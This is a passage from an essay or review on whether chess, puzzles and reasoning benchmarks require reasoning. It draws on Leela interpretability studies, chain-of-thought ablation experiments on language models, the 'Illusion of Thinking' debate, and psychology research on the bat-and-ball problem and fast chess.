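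Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela sometimes computes the right move and then plays a different one. They read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In nearly half of these puzzles, the discarded line led to checkmate. A probe could still identify the player's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, so the look-ahead was still working.

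Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. A system can therefore fail a test of a capacity that it has and has just used. Someone who looked only at Leela's moves would have counted these puzzles as evidence that it cannot look ahead.

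*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) followed the computation in more detail in a newer version of Leela. In its main example, White's queen can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7, a square Black's rook does not defend. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network treated h7 as defended, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The network had evidently computed which squares the rook defends and was using the result.

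If what Leela does internally counts as search, it is not much like Deep Blue's. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 internal features that most affected each of the network's top two moves and found that the two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. The network seems to assess its candidate moves side by side, whereas Deep Blue worked back through millions of separate positions.

All these studies are of Leela, not the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Jenner and colleagues note that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the one Ruoss and colleagues trained may also look ahead. If it does, it is not an example of strong chess without reasoning, though that would not prove that chess requires reasoning.

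### Reasoning that somebody else did

Goldberg's objection about Stockfish is different. It would apply even to a network that did no reasoning during a game, because someone or something else may have done the reasoning for it.

The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many educated observers believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see anyone who knew the answer. Without realizing it, people who knew the answer leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when they straightened up.

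The questioner did the arithmetic and Hans only reported the answer, like the chess player in Block's example who copies one grandmaster's moves against another. Hans's success therefore does not show that arithmetic requires no thinking. He was very good at a different task, reading people's posture. Pfungst could discover this because the help came during the test, where he could remove it by using questioners who did not know the answer.

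Help given before the test is harder to remove than help given during it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions that researchers later use to test them, along with the answers. A model that repeats a stored solution to a mathematics problem has not worked it out, but whoever wrote the solution presumably did, so the model's success is not evidence that the problem can be solved without reasoning.

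Testing a system on new questions can show whether it memorized the answers, but the system may still benefit from having seen similar problems. Nwadike and colleagues describe a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem. The second has not seen the answer either, but it has learned from so many worked examples that it may be able to complete a familiar pattern instead, much as people rely on muscle memory.

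This may be true of the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Stockfish had never analyzed most of the positions that the network faced, so the network was not looking up answers. It had learned a general method of estimation by training on billions of Stockfish's results, and this method achieved much of what Stockfish does by searching.

Experiments can test how far such a method works on new kinds of position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to choose Stockfish's preferred moves. They then tested it on kinds of position that were not in its training data, such as boards with three white queens. On most of these boards, at least 96% of its moves were legal, although nobody had programmed the rules into it.

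Its strategy carried over less well. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. At Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related program. Yet on Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was about the same for Chess960 (1571) as for ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also lose some of their advantage without familiar openings, while Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position. The network had learned many of the results of Stockfish's search, but it could not work out a changed problem afresh.

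Results like these lead some researchers to say that such a network does not understand chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes to detect human concepts, such as control of the center, in the activations of the network from Ruoss and colleagues. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper ones. It also fell when probes trained on ordinary chess were tested on Chess960 positions. For knights on strong advanced squares, for example, it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%.

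Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorized patterns than on abstract understanding. The evidence for this is fairly weak. A probe trained on ordinary positions may transfer badly to other positions even if the network does not, and a network could understand chess through concepts that people do not use. The aimless rook moves are a better sign that the network lacks understanding, because a player who understood that the aim is checkmate would not stay in a winning position forever. But both points concern understanding, and neither shows that the network takes no intermediate steps.

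Reasoning done in advance rescues only some claims that a task requires thinking. A strong network that does no reasoning while it plays would refute the claim that a player must reason during the game, wherever its skill came from. Similarly, the rule for Nim refutes the claim that a player needs long foresight, even though a mathematician had to think hard to discover the rule. But a network that learned from Stockfish's searches cannot refute the claim that strong chess depends on reasoning by somebody or something at some point.

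Other networks that play well without a search program are no better as counterexamples to this broader claim. Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network that had learned from the results of searches that used an earlier network. Miłosz and colleagues improved a Leela network by having it play itself without search, but that network had already learned from searches. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a general language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reached a rating of 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Nobody had trained it specially on Stockfish's estimates, but the text it learned from presumably included many games that people had thought about.

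### Hidden reasoning in language models

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tests language models without letting them write out their reasoning. Each item gives the model a problem and then an unrelated task, and the model must indicate its answer to the problem by choosing which language to do the task in. For example, it might be told to respond in Spanish if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The first word of the response reveals the answer, so the model can use only hidden reasoning.

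The researchers gave 4,000 such items to 18 models not designed to write out long reasoning. The items covered arithmetic, cause and effect, logic, positions in space and other subjects. GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 74.7%, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 11.5%.

English was always the wrong answer in the main test, so a model could have scored well by always switching to the other language. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore gave the models another 800 items in which English was always right, and they averaged 86.5%. If a model ignored the problems and used English at some fixed rate, its scores on the two tests would add up to about 100%. Llama 4 Scout's 11.5% on the main test fits this pattern if it answered nearly everything in English, but GPT-4.5's 74.7% does not, unless its score on the English items was far below the average.

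Hagendorff and Fabi also tried sums with larger and larger numbers. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and lost only 5.9 points as the sums got harder, whereas Qwen2.5-72B lost 65.9. The incorrect totals that the models had to reject were always about 20% too high or too low, so a rough estimate was enough. Hagendorff and Fabi admit that they cannot rule out shortcuts. But even a model that estimates has to compare its estimate with the stated total and choose a language accordingly. These are intermediate steps, though easier ones than exact addition.

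A test of this kind can show only that the system got the right answer. To find the steps it took, researchers have looked inside language models, as others did with Leela. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would first identify the state as Texas, then name its capital, Austin. The researchers found internal features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. So it had used the unstated middle step. They also found a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, which suggests that a model can reason its way to an answer and recall it at the same time.

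The same team studied how the model adds. Hagendorff and Fabi recount that the model worked out the approximate size of the total along one path and the exact last digit along another, in parallel, rather than simply recalling memorized sums. People who learned to add at school do not usually do it this way, but the model still computes intermediate results and combines them.

Nwadike and colleagues would not call any of this reasoning. By their definition, a system reasons only if it chooses each step based on the last one and continues until it finds what it is looking for, however long that takes. A single forward pass cannot do this because it has a fixed number of layers, so they want researchers to study the steps a model writes out.

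This definition identifies a real difference, and it makes it much easier to establish that a system does not reason. Leela's network has 15 layers whether a position is trivial or very hard, so by this definition it never reasons, and we can know that without looking inside it. But the definition also weakens the conclusion. If Leela solves a puzzle in one pass, the puzzle does not require a search of unlimited length. It may still require working out the second move before choosing the first, which is what most people would mean by thinking ahead.

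## What happens when a model's written reasoning is switched off

Researchers can give a language model the same questions twice, first letting it write out its steps and then making it answer at once. This is much easier than the slow work of looking for hidden steps inside a network. The model and the questions stay the same, so the difference in score seems to show which tasks need reasoning.

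An unchanged score after written reasoning is switched off shows at most that this model could do without written reasoning, because it may still have used hidden reasoning. People go too far when they conclude from such a score that the task needs no reasoning. They also go too far when they conclude from a lower score that the task does need it, since the drop has several possible explanations, and only one of them is that the task requires written steps.

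### Which tests benefit

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 experiments from 110 papers that compared answers with and without written reasoning, using models from 2024 and earlier. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

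The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Written reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but made almost no difference on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a test of college subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question itself or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit in mathematics and logic came from carrying out calculations rather than setting them up. Results improved further when the researchers passed the model's equations to an ordinary solver program.

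The other tests may still need reasoning. One of them, MuSiQue, consists of questions meant to require combining several facts, yet written reasoning didn't improve scores overall. The models may have combined the facts internally, or the questions may have had shortcuts like those in HotpotQA; the scores fit both explanations. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) leaves a similar doubt. ChatGPT models had to give the shortest possible answers to puzzles designed to trap hasty thinkers, and they still solved most of them. The paper attributes this to "well-developed intuition", but hidden reasoning steps could have produced the same answers.

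The pattern may also depend more on how many steps the questions take than on their subject. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models without mathematics, using sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences, Claude scored 99.2% without written reasoning and 100% with it. On hard questions about much more deeply nested ones, written reasoning raised its score from 18.0% to 58.8%.

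### Reasoning models that skip their thinking

Sprague and colleagues prompted the models in their study to write out steps. Since 2024, companies have also trained *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning, often with false starts and checks, before they present a solution. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, skipped this stage by filling the space reserved for thinking with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, then letting the model continue from there.

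Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with its written reasoning switched off, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. On two tests of formal theorem proving, the model did about as well as it did with its usual reasoning and wrote less than a third as much. On the other tests, which covered competition mathematics and programming, it generally did worse with one attempt per problem but caught up when it had many.

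Counting a problem as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds can hide a large difference between models. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model with a 50% chance per attempt is five times as reliable, but its chance of solving the problem at least once is hardly any higher. Many attempts are useful if something can pick out the correct one, as a proof checker does in theorem proving. On an exam that allows one answer per question, the more reliable model would score much higher.

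Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal length. With about 700 tokens per problem on a set of competition problems, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At that length, a model that starts by exploring may have to answer before it has made progress. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

Ma and colleagues removed only the exploration before the solution, and the model still wrote out the solution step by step, so these results don't show that the problems can be solved without written reasoning. Even instructing a model to answer directly may not work, since *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models reason anyway.

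The model had also learned from long passages of reasoning by the larger DeepSeek-R1. A comparable model without this training did much worse on several of the tests. So, like the chess network that learned from Stockfish's searches, the first model may have been able to skip some reasoning because another system had already done much of it.

### Tests of reading other people's minds

*To Think or Not To Think* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of inferring what people believe, want or feel. HiToM's questions are about beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The cleanest comparisons are for two Qwen3 models, because each can run with thinking on or off.

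| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Across all the model families, reasoning models did better on ToMBench, worse on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation, which helps in mathematics, can hurt social reasoning. On HiToM, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

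Another possible explanation is that a token limit cut off many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. That is around 8,000 characters of English, and the wrong answers clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters.

When Qwen3-8B had to stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score on HiToM rose to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off. Written reasoning therefore helped this model on this test, although simply comparing its scores with thinking on and off had suggested that it did harm.

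Averages can also hide differences on individual questions. On the HiToM questions with four levels of belief, Qwen3-32B got 107 right with thinking on and 97 with it off, but only 58 of those questions were the same.

### Tasks where writing out steps does harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found that AI models can score much lower with written reasoning than without it. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and gave versions of them to the models. The difference between the two scores therefore can't measure how much reasoning a task requires, because that amount can't be negative.

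Models also did worse on three of the tasks when they reasoned first. In one, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. In another, models had to recognize a face among others that fit the same verbal description. All six models did worse after reasoning in words, though for one the drop was too small to rule out chance.

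In the remaining task, models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature predicted the category for eight of the ten, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly. With written reasoning it took 12.5, and it often failed to finish within the limit of 15. It seems to have kept looking for a general rule, although the correct answers were already in its text. When Liu and colleagues told it firmly to match license plates, the disadvantage disappeared, so reasoning had led the model to a worse method.

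On the other three tasks, models did not consistently share the human weakness. People choose badly between apartments after hearing dozens of facts about them, presumably because they can't keep the facts in mind. Models can reread the facts, and written reasoning mostly helped them choose. When the task was to spot logical inconsistencies, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences but slightly lowered the scores of two other models. It made no significant difference when models judged how far to fill a glass so that water would reach the rim at a given tilt. So the effect of deliberating depends on who or what is doing the task, as well as on the task.

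Whether written reasoning helps can also depend on a model's instructions. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trick prompts, such as a recipe that gives contradictory quantities of milk. Reasoning models often tried to solve these anyway and did worse than GPT-4o. But when models were told to decline unanswerable questions and could write as much as they liked, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average.

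### From failure to necessity

Suppose a model gets 90% on a test with written steps and 20% without them. This doesn't prove that the task requires written steps, because another system might solve it without them. Proofs about what a single pass can compute support the claim that written steps are required for a few kinds of problem, but most tests have no such proof.

A stronger model may not need the written steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. They tested DeepSeek models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the largest, with 671 billion, the probe soon became highly accurate, so its answer was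 usually fixed before it had written much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wu and colleagues that the most effective length of written reasoning shrinks as models become more capable.

The difference between the two scores therefore measures only roughly how much one model, at its size and with its training, needs written steps on one test, because switching off the text also removes the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Dots can't record an intermediate result, so the model in that study needed extra computation, not written steps. The article also describes a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which replacing correct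 reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely debated failures came from a 2025 Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested models on four puzzles that get harder with more pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255.

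Shojaee and colleagues compared matched models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better. Thinking gave a clear advantage on medium puzzles, but on large ones both kinds of model scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers suggested that this approach to AI might be meeting a fundamental barrier.

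Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible, but the study had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded.

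*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) added that small errors accumulate. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But this can't explain the failures at eight disks, because the same model would complete the 255 moves 97% of the time. A later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, which dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, reported that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also made an error every 40 moves on average with five disks, it would have failed to complete the 31 moves more than half the time, but it was almost perfect. Its errors evidently became more frequent as the puzzle grew.

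Other experiments confirmed that lack of space was not the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached this conclusion after repeating the Tower of Hanoi test with no answers cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro give only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. The number of pieces was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

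The 2025 models did have a weakness, then, but it is little evidence of what the puzzles require. When a model fails both with and without thinking, the comparison can't show whether written steps are necessary. An ordinary program solves the Tower of Hanoi without writing any reasoning. A model with its thinking off still lists its moves one by one, with the earlier moves in view, so it has not really stopped writing steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have the problem.

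Lawsen's version is also a different task, because writing the program requires knowing a method, whereas listing the moves requires carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake. The Apple team defended their ban on such programs by comparing the models to a student who has to do an integral by hand so the teacher can see whether the student understands it. That is a good reason for the ban if the aim is to test execution, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out whether models can work out how to solve the puzzle.

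### Whether the written steps cause the answer

Even when a model writes out its reasoning and then answers correctly, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average effect was half a percentage point or less for more than 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%.

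A step that scores low on this measure can still matter, because it may help only by leading to a later step that the model has not yet written. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the model might never have written the remaining steps without the deleted ones. The researchers partly answered this objection by training a model on the shortened reasoning. On new problems, the average length of its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488 while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least some of the missing text had been unnecessary.

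In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool. In some cases, the researchers could use a probe to detect the decision in the model's activations before the model had written a word. When they altered the activations to push the model toward the opposite choice, it changed its decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

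A model can also write much of its reasoning after its answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give if stopped at each point in its reasoning. Even on difficult tests, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after that answer had changed for the last time. Some of this later reasoning may be useful checking that happened to confirm the answer.

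How much of the text matters depends on the questions. Boppana and colleagues compared MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probes could often identify the final answer from the start, long before a second model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the models once a probe was confident of the answer cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU with little loss of accuracy, but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

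## Whether people reason when they solve the same task

Psychologists can't switch off a person's reasoning the way researchers can switch off a model's written steps, but they can hurry people, distract them or ask them to think aloud. They use these methods to try to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people usually reason when they do a task, whether they can do it without reasoning, and whether they do worse when prevented from reasoning. For example, someone may work out 12 × 12 as 120 + 24 from habit, even though she knows the answer by heart and would do just as well in a hurry. Only the second question bears directly on whether a task requires people to reason, because one person doing it without reasoning is enough to show that it doesn't.

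Psychologists study what people usually do by timing their answers or having them talk while they work. To study what people can do without reasoning, they often use the *two-response method*. A participant must first give whatever answer comes to mind, under a tight deadline and while remembering something unrelated, such as a pattern of crosses. The participant then sees the problem again and gives a final answer with no time limit.

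To learn whether reasoning helps, psychologists compare people who work under such constraints with people who do not. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that made this comparison on a wide range of puzzles designed to mislead. The constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, so extra time and attention helped, but people gave most of their correct answers without them. On some tasks deliberation does harm, as when people describe a face in words before trying to recognize it.

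These methods restrict *deliberation*, which psychologists define as slow and effortful. But reasoning, in the sense of working through intermediate steps, can be quick and easy, since a person can take two easy steps in a couple of seconds. A correct answer under pressure is therefore good evidence that a person did not need to deliberate, but much weaker evidence that they took no steps. De Neys admits that even the conclusion about deliberation is never certain. No theory specifies how many seconds a person needs to deliberate, so a skeptic can always reply that the deadline left enough time for it.

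### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Shane Frederick included the problem in his 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test, and it became the standard example of a question that requires reflection. On the usual account, everybody thinks of 10 cents first, and the few who get the right answer do so because they stop, notice the mistake and correct it.

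Response times seem to support this account. In the data from *Slower is not always better*, people who answered correctly took longer than people who gave the tempting wrong answer. But they may have spent the extra time checking an answer they already had, just as a language model may keep writing after its answer is fixed.

*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) tested this with the two-response method in seven studies. Many of the people who solved the problem after deliberating had already solved it in their first, hurried answer. Bago and De Neys concluded that these people deliberate to verify a correct intuition rather than to correct a wrong one. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys) found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with getting the first answer right (0.44) than with correcting an initial mistake (0.22).

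It is less clear that people can solve the problem quickly without ever having deliberated about one like it. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem with different contents and numbers. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the participant must choose the number of cats from 40, 60, 10 and 20 (the answer is 20). Participants saw the first sentence for two seconds, then a grid with four crosses to memorize, then the whole problem. They had five seconds to give a first answer, about as long as it takes to read the problem.

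Of the 62 participants, 38 mostly got both their first and final answers wrong throughout, even after an hour of practice. Another 10 got the early problems wrong but then learned to solve them. The remaining 14 gave a correct final answer to the first problem, but only five of them also gave correct first answers from the start. Most of the other solvers got a problem right after deliberating once or twice, and from then on their first answers were usually right.

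Whether solvers need to deliberate depends on which problems we count. Over the whole hour, most of their correct final answers followed a correct first answer. But on the first problem each person solved, only about five of 24 people had given a correct first answer. Some of those five may have seen the puzzle before, since 26 of the 62 participants said they had. This resembles the chess network that learned from Stockfish's searches, except that these people did the earlier work themselves.

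A short lesson has a similar effect. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) explained to people why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right, without giving them an equation or a trick. In a preliminary study, the share who solved such problems rose from 21% to 68%. In the main experiments, which used the two-response method, most people gave correct first answers after the explanation, and the benefit lasted at least two months. In *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blogger who says they hate effortful thought describes acquiring such intuitions in ordinary life. The other two questions on Frederick's test, about ratios and exponential growth, seem obvious to the blogger, but the bat and ball problem still takes a minute or so of staring.

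Researchers still disagree about how often people solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively. Meyer and Frederick, who published 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants in 2023, doubt that most correct answers come without reflection, according to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. In Byrd's own research, which used recordings of people thinking aloud, the share of correct answers that showed no sign of reflection ranged from about 20% to 80% across problems, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end. But people may not say every step aloud, and Byrd leaves open whether the quick solvers were doing algebra or using a rule of thumb.

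People probably solve the problem in steps, even when they answer quickly. Raoelison and De Neys suggest that people may learn to halve the tempting answer. In the problem about dogs and cats, that means subtracting 300 from 340 to get 40, then dividing by two. The second step depends on the first, so this is reasoning, though very short, even if it takes two seconds and no noticeable effort. Solvers also have to recognize when to halve, because Raoelison and De Neys mixed in problems where the tempting answer was correct, and people got nearly all of those right. The experiments are good evidence that people do not need to deliberate each time, but they do not show that people can solve the problem without reasoning.

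Language models went through a similar change within a few years. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, wrote 150 new versions of the three questions on Frederick's test. GPT-3, released in 2020, got 5.3% right in its latest version and gave the tempting wrong answer 86.7% of the time. It could do the arithmetic, since it got every question of the bat-and-ball type right when the researchers removed the phrase "more than", which makes that type tricky. GPT-4 got 98.6% of the 150 right, but it could write out its steps, and Hagendorff and Fabi thought this probably explained much of the improvement.

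But in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, the version of the study that Hagendorff and Fabi published with Michal Kosinski, ChatGPT models also solved most of the puzzles with the briefest possible answers. They could solve them without writing out steps, as practiced people can without deliberating. On a larger set that included trick questions, such as where whales have their gills, GPT-3 got 10.5% right without examples and 77.5% with 45 solved examples. Hagendorff and Fabi note that the reflection questions of each type are so alike that GPT-3 may have picked up a simple rule from the examples, much as a person might learn to halve the tempting answer.

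### Chess in a hurry

Gelernter thought that no human being could play chess without thinking. Fast games are an obvious test of this claim because they leave little time to examine possible replies. A player with five minutes for forty moves has an average of 7.5 seconds for each. If chess skill consists mostly of searching ahead, the best players at slow chess should lose much of their advantage in fast games.

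*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' results in blitz tournaments with their overall ratings. Players had less than 5% of the normal time, yet their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Most of what makes someone good at slow chess evidently goes along with being good at fast chess.

The 81% figure measures how well blitz results predict ratings, not how much of chess skill is recognition rather than search. If having no time to search made every player exactly 300 rating points weaker, the order of the players and the gaps between them would stay the same. Blitz results would then predict ratings perfectly, even though search added 300 points to every player's rating. Fast and slow skills may also be correlated because the same people practice both. Burns wrote that search is "undoubtedly important",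 and he found that differences between players tended to shrink in blitz, though less so among stronger players.

In 2003, Chabris and Hearst counted blunders to measure how much worse players' moves get when they have less time. They compared games from a yearly tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played at less than 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They used a chess program to find the blunders, which were generally moves it rated at least a pawn and a half worse than its own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. A player who makes forty moves a game would therefore blunder about once every five games at the slow pace and once every three or four at the faster pace.

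Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that it was small, because the players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time. If search were the key to their play and the number of positions they examined fell in proportion to the time, one would expect a larger increase. But Gobet also pointed out that a blunder count includes only gross mistakes, and that strong players more often lose by accumulating small ones. The players' moves may therefore have worsened more than the count shows.

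Practice at speed may also matter. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) rechecked the same rapid games with a stronger program in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*. They found 7.21 blunders per thousand moves, compared with 5.84 in rapid games from the 2002–2007 tournaments. They think the rate fell mainly because players had adapted to the shorter time limits that most tournaments introduced after 2000. But the players at Monaco also had higher ratings by then, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice.

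Fast chess shows that grandmasters can play very well with little deliberation. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that Kasparov's level fell only slightly when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. But this does not show that anyone can play well without looking ahead at all. A player can examine several lines of play in thirty seconds, and perhaps one or two in a few seconds. Recognition and search also work together. In the theory that Gobet defends, a player recognizes a promising move, imagines the position after it, recognizes something in that position, and so on. This sequence is reasoning, even though each act of recognition is quick.

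### Babbling and GPT-2

If grandmasters can play with so little deliberation, ordinary conversation may need hardly any. In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that much of what people say relies on "low order correlations", or patterns in which words tend to follow others. He called such talk babbling. It includes remarks about the weather, complaints about the other political party and, in his opinion, most of what he sees in inspirational talks.

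Hanson's best evidence came from eighteen years of grading. The median student, he wrote, learns which words go together and which combinations have pleasant associations. When the right answer to an exam question differs from the one these associations suggest, most students get it wrong. Such questions are the right kind of test because they distinguish reasoning from association, either of which can produce the right answer to an ordinary question. Altered test items do the same for machines. But Hanson reported an impression rather than scores, and a student who doesn't understand economics may still reason well about something else.

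*Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019) extends Hanson's argument, using examples of text by the language model GPT-2 that OpenAI released that year. The examples looked normal when Sarah Constantin skimmed them, but she found absurdities when she read carefully. A species of unicorn named for its distinctive horn had four horns in the next sentence, and in a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against "humans on autopilot".

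She also thought that people on autopilot talk in much the same way. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple math problem. She had taught schoolteachers who were very bad at mathematical reasoning but witty and engaging after hours. She inferred that a person can lack whatever math tests measure and still seem smart in conversation.

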